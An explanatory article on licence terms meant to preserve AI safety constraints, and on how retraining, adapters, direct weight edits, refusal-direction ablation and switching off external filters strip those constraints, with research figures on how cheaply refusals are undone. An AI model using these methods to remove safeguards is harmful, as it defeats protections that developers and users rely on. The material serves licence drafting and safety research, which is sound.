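# Licence terms that require AI systems to keep their ethical constraints, and how retraining can remove those constraints without a code edit

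## Licences, model weights and the idea of an ethical continuity requirement

An ethical continuity requirement is a term in a software licence that obliges anyone who modifies or redistributes an AI system to keep the system's ethical constraints. An ethical constraint is anything the makers put in the system to stop it from doing, or helping with, something they judged wrong. Examples include a chatbot's trained tendency to decline questions about making nerve gas and a separate program that blocks certain images before a user sees them. "Ethical continuity requirement" is a descriptive label with no fixed legal meaning. None of the licences described below uses the phrase, though some contain terms that fit it at least in part.

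### What a licence does

Copyright gives the owner of a program the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. A licence is the owner's permission for someone else to do some of these things, nearly always on conditions. A person who copies the program while ignoring the conditions has no permission and infringes the copyright. Many licences are also contracts, in which the user promises something in exchange for permission. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) uses "licence" in this contractual sense and identifies two separate claims, infringement and breach of contract, that an owner could bring against someone who breaks the terms.

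The second claim matters because copyright covers only certain acts, and merely running a program one already has may not be among them. Hacktivismo, a group that writes anti-censorship software, discussed this in the notes to a licence it wrote. According to the group, some experts on free-software licences hold that a pure licence can attach conditions only to acts that copyright reserves to the owner. A rule about how people use the software would then have to come from a contract. Hacktivismo wanted such rules, so it declared its licence to be a contract.

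American courts have been considering the same issue in a lawsuit over the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known free-software licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, sued the television maker Vizio for source code that it says the GPL entitles buyers to. Vizio answered that the GPL is only a copyright licence. A federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to a state court, which handles contract disputes, according to *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts*, a report on the news site LWN. In December 2023 the state court held that the Copyright Act does not displace the contract claim, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). The ruling let the claim proceed but did not settle it. Ahead of a trial set for August 2026, the law firm Baker Botts noted that the Conservancy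 would still have to prove that a contract existed.

A permissive licence, such as the MIT or Apache licence, lets the recipient do almost anything with the code, including building it into a closed commercial product. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who redistributes the program, with or without changes, to pass along the freedom to copy and change it further, under the GNU Project's definition in *What is Copyleft?*. Developers first claim copyright, which lets them attach conditions, and then give everyone permission to use, modify and redistribute the code provided the distribution terms stay the same.

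An irrevocable licence, such as the Apache licence, is one that the owner cannot withdraw from a licensee who keeps its conditions. If a developer releases a model under such a licence with no duty to keep safeguards, the developer cannot later impose that duty on people who hold that release, and can only include it in the licence for the next one.

### What a released AI system contains

People speak of "releasing a model" as if it were one object. A release may contain any of these:

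- program code, which loads the model and carries out its calculations;
- weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network responds, which sit in files of their own, apart from the program;
- configuration files, which record settings such as the dimensions of the network;
- a system prompt, a text of standing instructions that the program places before each conversation;
- external filters, separate programs or models that check inputs or outputs and that an operator can switch off without touching the main model;
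- documents, such as the licence itself and a description of how the developer trained and tested the system.

Developers often release some of these and withhold others. Contractor and colleagues quote a passage describing how OpenAI first released its language model GPT-2. It published a much smaller version with the code for generating text, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, whether or not its developer publishes the rest.

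A training program sets a network's weights, starting from numbers that are close to random. It gives the network an example, such as the beginning of a sentence, compares the output with the one the developer wanted, and shifts the weights by tiny amounts in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After very many such steps, the network does the task well. Fine-tuning continues this process from finished weights, using new examples, usually far fewer than the original training used. One of the cases in Contractor and colleagues' paper is a classifier that sorts sentences into positive and negative. Its makers fine-tuned BERT, a general language model, on Wikipedia sentences that carried those labels.

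Chatbot developers use this kind of further training to instil refusal behaviour, the tendency to decline certain requests. But anyone who holds the weights can train them further too. This usually produces a file in the same format with somewhat different numbers, and the program that loads it needs no edit. "Retraining" is a more useful word than "fine-tuning" wherever this contrast with code edits matters.

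### Three kinds of term

Licences that try to govern the ethics of software use three kinds of terms, which are easy to confuse. An invented clause for each may help tell them apart.

- A use restriction forbids certain uses, whatever the state of the model: "You will not use the Model, or any model You make from it, to plan violence against any person."
- A pass-on term has to reappear in the licence of every copy or derivative model, meaning a model that someone made by changing, merging or building on the first: "If You give anyone the Model, or a model You made from it, You will do so under this same License."
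- A preservation term forbids removing or weakening a safeguard: "You will not remove, disable or weaken any safeguard in the Model."

The preservation term is the core of an ethical continuity requirement. The use restriction and the pass-on term cannot replace it, because a licensee can break any one of the three while complying with the other two. A hospital toxicologist might retrain the model to discuss lethal doses, use it only to treat poisoned patients, and send a colleague a copy with the licence attached. This would break only the preservation term. A user who persuades an unmodified model to help plan an assault breaks only the use restriction. A reseller who removes the licence text from an unmodified copy and sells it to a firm that uses it to translate recipes breaks only the pass-on term.

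The toxicologist is a difficult case because they have harmed nobody. A preservation term applies before any harm occurs, and even if none follows. This appeals to developers who expect to learn of misuse too late. The licence also needs the pass-on term, because otherwise the first recipient could give the model to a second who would not be bound by the preservation term.

### Where the idea came from

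The oldest of these licences, the Hacktivismo Enhanced-Source Software License Agreement, already had all three kinds of term. Hacktivismo released it in November 2002 to keep governments and companies from using its software for censorship or human rights abuses, as Fisher (2002) reported in *Hackers Fight Censorship, Human Rights Violations*. The agreement prohibits using the software for surveillance or human rights violations, requires the same licence on every copy and derivative, and limits what modified versions may contain. No copy may include "any code or functionality that subverts the security of the Software", or anything that betrays the user's expectation of privacy. The GNU Project does not count the agreement as a free-software licence because it restricts the jobs people may use the software for and, separately, the jobs that modified versions can do.

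Hacktivismo's drafters saw that someone can weaken a safeguard without changing how it looks. They gave the example of a 256-bit encryption key in which a programmer has fixed 200 of the bits at zero, leaving only 56 that can vary. The licence forbids this, and it requires keys of the common RSA type to have at least 2,048 bits. The drafters had an advantage that drafters of AI licences lack, because a backdoor in an ordinary program consists of instructions that a reader of the source code can hope to find, and anyone can count the bits in a key.

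Diana Cooper, then a law student at the University of Ottawa, proposed something similar for robots. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes her Ethical Robot License, which would have required designers to ship privacy settings that collect personal data only from people who opt in, and barred users from modifying a robot into a weapon. It would also have required builders to register their modifications in a central database.

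The better-known Hippocratic License, written by Coraline Ada Ehmke, took a different approach. Ehmke founded the Organisation for Ethical Source in 2020. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’*, a chapter in a handbook for researchers, traces the ethical source movement to the growing use of open-source software in mass surveillance and racial profiling. An early version of the licence banned using the software to violate human rights law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) goes further and regulates the licensee's conduct in general. A company that uses forced labour, or denies workers equal pay for equal work, breaks the licence even if the software played no part. Licensees must release derivative works under the same licence, and they lose all rights to the software if they fail to remedy a violation within 30 days of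 notice.

Ehmke's licence therefore carries forward a standard of behaviour for people but does not require them to preserve the program's features. A licensee who had violated no human rights could delete every safety check in the code and still comply, provided the modified version carried the licence and a notice of the change.

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, brought the approach to machine learning. Contractor and colleagues first circulated their proposal in 2020. Journals and conferences expected researchers to publish code and models, but those models could produce fake video or fake news. Contractor and colleagues thought a licence with limits on use was less extreme than withholding the model, and they showed how to draft the limits from existing documents. They used the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, to derive a clause against altering a person's likeness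 to damage that person's reputation. Other clauses came from the technical fact sheets that accompany some models. One weather model was trained only on data about the northeastern United States and did poorly elsewhere, so its clause forbids using it to forecast weather outside that region.

RAIL was meant to pass on the developer's judgement about what a system is fit for. The sample licence at the end of the paper requires every distribution to include a complete copy of the licence, and its limits on use extend to derivative works. It does not require licensees to keep existing safeguards. Its closest provision requires a licensee who discovers that the software is accidentally spreading lies to add countermeasures. Because the licence expressly permits derivative works, a licensee could retrain the model until it refused nothing and lawfully distribute it, as long as nobody used it for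 a forbidden purpose.

Ivan Vendrov and Nat Kozak came closer to the idea of continuity. The GPL interested Vendrov and Kozak, in *A Viral License for AI Safety*, because it attaches the property "free software" to code through any number of copying steps. They asked whether a property such as "safe", or at least "audited by an AI safety org", could perpetuate itself in the same way, so that the first artificial general intelligence would inherit it from the code and models its builders had used. Most of their draft clauses concern the conduct of developers. Whoever builds on the code or the pre-trained model would publish the results under the same licence or a stricter one, might have to show the model to an outside safety researcher before release, and might have to follow a list of practices such as red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. (A more recent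 proposal from Yale, which DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026) describes, also adapts copyleft to AI, but what it carries forward is disclosure of a model's design and training data.)

The analogy with the GPL is attractive but misleading on one point. Software is "free" in the GPL's sense because a legal text grants certain permissions, and anyone who receives the code with that text gets the same permissions. Safety, however, depends on how the system behaves, and a modified model can behave quite differently from its parent while carrying an identical licence. Vendrov and Kozak seem to have recognised this difficulty, since they suggested that a committee might keep an automated benchmark and test new code against it. A reader who commented on their post doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a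 company's lawyer to decide whether the company was obeying them.

A licence term such as "do not remove the ethical constraints" names what must be kept, but it may not settle whether retraining counts as removal. Suppose that someone downloads a model under this licence, trains it further on new examples and publishes the result. The program code is identical, and the system prompt, external filter and licence are still in place. The file of weights holds as many numbers as before, but many have shifted slightly, and the model now answers requests that it used to decline.

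## Where an ethical constraint sits: in code, in instructions or in weights

Whether someone has removed an ethical constraint depends partly on where it was. Developers put constraints in program code (usually as an external filter), in the system prompt, or in the weights of the main model. Programmers compare two versions of a program with a diff, which lists every line added, deleted or altered. A diff of the code shows that a filter has gone, but it shows that a system prompt has gone only if it covers the file that holds the prompt. If the constraint was in the weights, a diff can show only that one large file of numbers has replaced another.

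### A safeguard in code

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, in August 2022 with a separate image checker. *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company's announcement, describes the checker as "included by default in the overall software package" and adds that users can readily adjust the checker's parameters.

After the image model produces a picture, the checker converts it into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to a fixed set of "not safe for work" concepts. If it is too close to any of them, the program withholds the picture. The developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to a documentation note by natolambert, *Add safety module functionality to readme*.

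Very little code connects the checker to the image model. The script that generates pictures grew by 26 lines when Patrick Esser, one of the model's developers, added the checker in *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*. Removing the checker takes an edit of about the same size, which anyone who compares the two versions will see.

Users can often turn off a constraint without editing any code, because the software includes a setting for it. The French news site ActuIA noted that the classifier "can be disabled". Replicate, a company that hosts other people's models, describes a similar arrangement for later image models in its help page *Safety checking*. The checker is on for website visitors, but developers who call the model from their own programs can switch it off or use a different one, since it sometimes flags harmless pictures. Either choice changes a setting for one run and leaves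 the published source code as it was. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that external filters for open-weight models are valuable to release but "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model.

One strength of this kind of filter is that retraining the main model does not change it. Replicate runs its checker on every fine-tuned derivative of the image models it covers, and the checker screens their images in the same way as images from the original models.

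Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead used a new adult-content filter on its training data, so the finished model had no separate part for a user to switch off. Artnet News reported that the filter had removed the model's ability to make explicit images. Stability AI's later policy statement, *Stable Safety*, lists filtered training data alongside filters on the company's hosted services and a licence that restricts use.

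### A safeguard in instructions

A system prompt is also a separate part, though it consists of ordinary sentences. A developer can remove it by deleting or rewriting the text. In 2023, Meta dropped the default system prompt from its Llama 2 chatbot, without changing the weights, because broad instructions to be cautious were making the model refuse harmless questions.

The text often sits in a configuration file or a chat template, a file that sets how the program arranges instructions and messages before passing them to the model. Changing the text can leave only a small trace. *Add Default System Prompt*, a proposal by abrooks9944 for a model that handles images and text, moves a sentence about "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" into the defaults by changing one line in each of two configuration files. A diff shows this change in readable English only if it covers those files as well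 as the program code.

People who build on a model can miss such a change until it affects them. In yuchenlin's *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, a user of one of Meta's later models ran the old and new templates side by side and found that an update had added a default message about dates. The addition was harmless, but an update could remove a safety instruction in the same way.

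Even this comparison is impossible when a company runs the model on its own servers, because outsiders have no earlier version of a hidden system prompt to compare with the current one. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found that OpenAI's GPT-5 could still give the current date after he had supplied his own system prompt, because the company had placed a hidden one before his.

A system prompt also works only because training has made the model follow such instructions. Further training can weaken this tendency without any change to the prompt.

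### A safeguard in the weights

A toy calculation shows how a trained constraint can fade while the program stays the same. Suppose that a model refuses one type of request with probability p, and that a single weight, w, determines p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

The model nearly always refuses when w is large, and refuses half the time when w = 0. Suppose w starts at 3, so that p is about 0.95, and someone trains the model on examples of this request labelled "comply". A standard training penalty for such an example is −ln(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model nearly always complies and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The slope of this penalty with respect to w is p. Each training step lowers w by the slope multiplied by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 1, each step subtracts p from w.

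| Training steps | w | Probability of refusal, p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.45 |

The formula is the whole program, and it is identical in every row. The weight w is still there at the end, with a different value. It is hard to pick out any one step as the one that removes the constraint, because the first step changes w the most but lowers the refusal rate by only about seven percentage points, while the third lowers it by sixteen.

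The same process can also raise w. A step on an example labelled "refuse" would add 1 − p to w. One such step after the fourth would bring w back up to about 0.35, and that value alone would not show the five steps that led to it.

The toy is much simpler than a real language model, which has billions of weights. None of them is reserved for refusals, and each may contribute to many behaviours, so training that targets one behaviour can unintentionally change others, including refusals. Requests also vary in wording, so a model may keep refusing one wording but start answering another. Real training changes the weights in far smaller steps than the toy does. In the toy, anyone can calculate p from w, but the practical way to learn a real model's refusal rate is to run it on many requests and count the refusals.

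### What a comparison of weights can show

Retraining leaves a large trace in a model's weights. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports how many weights moved by more than a millionth when researchers fine-tuned three language models on school mathematics problems. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, about 1.2 billion of 8.2 billion weights moved, or 15%. The share was 28% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 31% in Mistral 7B. Since training on a harmless subject can change this many weights, a licensor who found a billion altered weights in somebody's copy would know that the person had trained the model, but not whether the training had affected its refusals.

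Working out what such a change does is much harder. Weight changes from fine-tuning "are not generally interpretable", according to *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). An experiment from November 2026 suggests that this is still largely true. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of language models and asked it to identify the sycophantic one, meaning the one trained to flatter its users. GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts, according to *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), an independent review of the work. It then picked correctly in all three pairs once it could also observe part of the models' internal activity on texts it chose, though Maier points out that guessing would do as well one time in eight.

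Methods that run both the original and the fine-tuned model have done better. *Diff Mining* (2026) feeds both models the same texts and ranks the words that the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original does. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two models' internal activity. The difference often points to the subject of the fine-tuning, even on the first few words of random text. Goel and colleagues trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in plain language, and the descriptions were accurate in two small-scale tests.

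Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. They suggest that such tools could help enforce licences. The tools could support a claim that a suspicious model descends from a licensed one, but they would not establish whether the descendant has lost a safeguard. The most direct evidence of that is how the model answers.

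### Hard cases

Weights sit in a file, so anyone who changes them has, in a plain sense, edited something. A licence could define modification as a change to any file in the release, which would cover retraining. The usual reason for treating source code differently is that a person can read it and see what it does, but a file's format does not always show what kind of content it holds. Willison (2026) describes how Drew Breunig put an ordinary program, a working emulator of a Nintendo games console's processor, into the weights of a small language model, which can now run *Super Mario Bros.* very slowly. In Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code*, a program fills 97% of a language model's stored weights with statistics about text, and training supplies the rest.

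Stable Diffusion's safety checker counts as a safeguard in code because a few lines of code call it, but the checker is itself a neural network. The download page for *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, published by the research group CompVis, lists a separate folder for the checker with a 1.22-gigabyte weights file. If someone retrained the checker until it flagged nothing, the program would still call it for every picture, and a comparison of the source code would show no change.

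Some developers leave the original weights unchanged and publish a small add-on file, often called an adapter, whose numbers the program combines with the original ones as it runs. In the toy example, the original file would still hold w = 3 and the add-on would hold −3.20, so the program would add them to get −0.20 and refuse 45% of the time. The original weights stay on the disk, and the constraint returns as soon as the user leaves the add-on out. This is a reason for a preservation term to include the verbs "disable or weaken", since "delete" doesn't describe this change and "remove" may not. But a term that treated every add-on as tampering would prohibit a lot of harmless work. For instance, *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) describes turning a plain-language description of a chore, such as picking out the important lines in a log, into a compact neural file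 that runs on the user's own machine.

Someone can also edit a model directly, by calculating new values for chosen weights and writing them in without any training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a small Qwen model at mathematics without training it. Astra found that the model tended to get stuck repeating itself, and altered 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, to suppress the repetition. The model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier considers the result real, but cautions that the edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical ability, and that the researchers made only one run at each level of testing they allowed. The editor need not be a stronger model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights edited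 itself and restored a damaged copy of itself.

Direct editing probably deserves its own category as a technique. It needs no training examples, and the change can be recorded compactly, as Takehi and colleagues did by publishing theirs as an exact list of differences. For a licence, the category matters mainly because it affects how terms should be worded. A term that forbids "fine-tuning away" a safeguard would not cover a direct edit, or some of the other operations that Casper and colleagues list as known to impair a model's safety, such as merging two models or storing the weights at lower precision.

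### Component or behaviour

The line between code and weights helps predict what evidence removing a constraint will leave, but it is a poor basis for a duty. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that Astra's edit is mathematically equivalent to a program adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs. The same change in behaviour can therefore come from altered weights or from altered code around untouched weights. A ban on changing the weights would miss the second route and would also forbid the mathematics training that changed a billion weights.

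For a licence, the distinction between a component and a behaviour matters more. A component is an identifiable part, such as an image checker or a system prompt. Keeping it means leaving it in place and running, which an inspector with access to the system can check. Drafters still have to name the component. Stable Diffusion's licence, which CompVis (2022) published with the model, "governs the use of the model (and its derivatives)", and lawyers could argue over whether a checker stored in a separate folder is part of "the model". A duty to keep a component also leaves a gap, because a checker that flags nothing and a prompt that has no effect on the model's output are both still in place.

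Trained refusals don't sit in a separate part of the model that a licence can identify, so a term meant to preserve them has to describe how the model behaves. Such a term would cover retraining, add-ons and direct edits without the drafter having to foresee each technique. However, the drafter has to specify which requests the model must keep refusing, how often, and who will test it. A licensee who retrains the model for an unrelated job could also break the term without knowing it.

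## How fine-tuning removes safety behaviour, by intent and by accident

In 2023, researchers showed that further training on as few as ten examples can make a chatbot answer most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. They also found that training for harmless purposes can weaken refusals, though usually by less. Later studies have confirmed both results on newer models and partly explained them. Accidental losses matter as much as deliberate ones for an ethical continuity requirement, because a company that only wanted a better coding assistant can end up with a model that breaks the licence.

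### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chatbots on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers fine-tune. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The researchers tested the chatbots on 330 other harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited. Another model, GPT-4, rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

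Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a model ten times the size of the smaller Llama for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned one refused five. They withheld the training data and the exact method to stop others from copying the work.

| Experiment | Model | Harmful examples | Before | After |
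|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 1.8% harmful | 88.8% harmful |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 1.8% harmful | 91.8% harmful |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | 0.3% harmful | 50.0% harmful |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 | 0.3% harmful | 80.0% harmful |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | withheld | 95% refused | 0.6% refused |

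The last row measures something different from the others, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless or mild answer. But in all five rows, weakening the models' safety behaviour took far fewer examples than the thousands or even millions developers had used to create it. In the first four rows, a hundred or fewer were enough to undo most of the effect.

In another of the 2023 experiments, the ten training examples contained nothing harmful, and none of the screening tools the researchers tried flagged them. Training on these examples still raised the harmfulness rate from zero to 87% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72% in Llama. Somebody who finds no dangerous content in a licensee's training data could therefore wrongly conclude that the retrained model has kept its safety behaviour.

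### An ability the model still has

A chatbot learns language, chemistry, computer code and much else during pre-training on a very large body of text, before any safety training. The 2023 results suggest that safety training mostly changes whether a model uses an ability, and leaves the ability in place.

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) on the experiments, points out that the fine-tuned models became willing to write malware and explain bomb-making, although nobody had trained them on those tasks. Ten examples could hardly have taught a model to program. Lermen's large Llama model also stopped refusing requests to violate copyright, a category missing from its training examples. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge rose only from 62% to 63%.

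In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues reported a more direct test in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, which examined the internals of models that had undergone harmless fine-tuning. If such a model answers more harmful requests, it may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. Counting refusals doesn't show which has happened.

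The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained the probe on each original model and applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. For each version, they calculated how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests lay:

d′ = (average score on harmful requests − average score on harmless requests) ÷ spread of the scores

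At the last word of the request, every fine-tuned version had a d′ between 97% and 113% of the original model's, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning had therefore preserved the distinction but changed something between recognising the request and answering it.

The probe shows that the information is present but doesn't prove that the model uses it. It also worked less well on requests from collections it was not trained on. On those requests, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation, so a modest part of the distinction may have faded. This account applies only to abilities that a model has already acquired, so removing refusals exposes little about a subject that the developer kept out of pre-training.

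### The first words of a reply

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training acts mainly on the first few of these choices, which they call shallow safety alignment.

A little probability theory shows why this is a weakness. Suppose that a harmful answer to a request x consists of the tokens h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

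P(h₁ … hₙ | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero by making the probability of its first token zero, even if the model would still be certain to complete the answer once given that token. The model then looks perfectly safe because it never begins the harmful answer, but anything that restores the first token also restores the rest.

Several measurements are consistent with this. On the 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The group then tested the base model, which Meta had pre-trained but not trained for safety. Starting each of its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its harmfulness rate from 69% to 2%. When they instead gave the Chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time.

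They also compared the safe and base versions token by token as both read the same harmful answers. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ P_safe(v) × ln(P_safe(v) ÷ P_base(v))

The sum is over every token v that could come next, and D is zero where the two versions agree. D was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so most of the change from safety training was in those first tokens.

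The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than this. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, so their examples don't show a reply that begins with harmful instructions and then stops. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own replies, a model that always opens with an apology almost never goes on to write harmful text, so it is almost never penalised for doing so.

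Fine-tuning on compliant answers changes the probabilities of these opening tokens most, much as the steps in the earlier toy calculation were largest where the model was surest to refuse. The 2024 experiments found this pattern in Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22% after two training steps, 76% after four and 88% after six. When the researchers kept the opening tokens close to their original probabilities during training, a similar run on harmful examples raised the rate to only about 5%. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but the method works as a defence only if the person doing the training cooperates.

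Shallowness probably doesn't explain everything. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama that could recover from a harmful opening, and it held up much better when they supplied the first words. It also lost less safety in harmless fine-tuning, but harmful examples could still make it unsafe. The detailed measurements come from two small models of 2023 and 2024, and developers can train differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, and the suppression remained strong well into the reply.

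### A direction that controls refusal

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of 13 open-weight chatbots had one direction in this space that controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma, for example, then declined to list the benefits of yoga, which it called "dangerous and potentially harmful".

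The finding held across models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The researchers could also build the suppression into the weights, which cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-weight model. In the largest model of each family, this changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell a little more, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what the models had learned to refuse.

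With its refusal direction suppressed, the largest Llama 2 chatbot complied with 63% of harmful test requests when it had no system prompt, but only 4% when it had Meta's default one. Constraints in a model's instructions can therefore partly make up for the loss of constraints in its weights. A system prompt made almost no difference to Alibaba's Qwen models, though, and Arditi and colleagues suspect that model families differ in how they respond to system prompts.

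They describe the work as an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something like "harm" or "danger". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found distinct directions for different kinds. Some components of refusal remained after suppression. But strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, which suggests a shared core with variations around it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises other work that found families of directions that can control refusal, and a separate direction for harmfulness.

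That separation helps make sense of Cao's results. The probe described above could still detect a request's harmfulness at its last word. The researchers also read the activity a few tokens later, at the last point before the answer begins, where the model computes its first word. At that point, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, while the others kept 87%. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those that a model went on to answer had moved furthest.

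This agrees with both earlier findings, since the loss appears along something like the refusal direction and when the model chooses its first word. Cao and colleagues say they have not shown which change causes the other. The result is awkward for a licence because a licensee could show that the model still recognises harmful requests as well as before, even though it answers most of them.

### Newer open-weight models

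Fine-tuning can still remove a model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before release. An extra stage of training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and the model could keep its performance on a difficult science test. That first step made the model willing to answer unsafe requests. OpenAI then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity to find out how dangerous its abilities could become.

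*RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a defence and also reports how models behave without one. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fulfilled between 72% and 79% of the harmful requests in three tests. Safety behaviour collapsed in the same way in a version with 14 billion weights, so its greater size and ability did not protect it.

A model's safety behaviour before retraining has become harder to describe, partly because people now use models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on an open model, compares that model with three other recent ones on 194 direct requests for malicious work. GLM-5.2 refused 72% outright, Kimi K3 70%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 59% and K2-Horizon 58%, though nobody had removed safety behaviour from any of them. When the malicious instructions were hidden in material the agent was handling, the share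 of full refusals ranged from 2.5% to 22.5%.

These figures aren't comparable with Llama 2's 95% in 2023, because the tasks are different and probably harder to judge. But a licensor can't safely assume that an unmodified model refuses nearly everything it should. If a derivative model refuses 60% of harmful tasks, the licensor can't tell whether retraining reduced its refusals without results from the original model on the same tasks.

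The understanding of accidental loss of safety behaviour has changed the most since 2023. The early experiments covered two models and three harmless datasets, and researchers have since measured far more combinations.

### Losing refusals by accident

The 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues also included training that was not meant to weaken safety. They fine-tuned the same chatbots on popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 32% with one collection and from 4.5% to 24% with another. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from below 1% to 16% and 12% respectively, and training it to answer questions about images raised its rate to 19%. The Llama increases occurred even with Meta's recommended settings, and less cautious settings generally made them larger.

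Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals, in both models and with every harmless dataset. A licensee who checked only for violent or hateful content could have missed these losses.

The 2024 follow-up found large differences between tasks and models. Training on conversation summaries raised Llama's rate from 1.5% to 23%, while training on database queries raised it to 15% and training on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma's rate stayed below 3% on all three tasks.

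Cao's 2026 study is the fullest account so far of how fine-tuning can weaken refusal by accident. The researchers trained eight models from five families on five harmless datasets, usually three times each. They counted refusal as weakened if a model's compliance rate on harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models.

The effect depended heavily on the kind of training data. Across the seven main models, general instructions with helpful answers weakened refusal in 39 of 42 runs, typically by 22 points. Coding instructions did so in 15 of 21 runs. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions changed compliance by a few points at most, except that mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, an open model. When asked how to rob a bank, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused before fine-tuning and after the mathematics training,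 but after training on general instructions it began its answer with "Plan the heist".

In most runs, the researchers trained a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights of two models on the three instruction-style datasets, every run weakened refusal, and the models then complied with between 41% and 84% of the harmful requests.

Random starting conditions also affected compliance rates, which differed by a median of five points, and by as much as 26, between otherwise identical runs. In four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the ten-point line while others did not. Two licensees could therefore follow the same plan with equal care, and only one of them would break a licence that set its limit at ten points.

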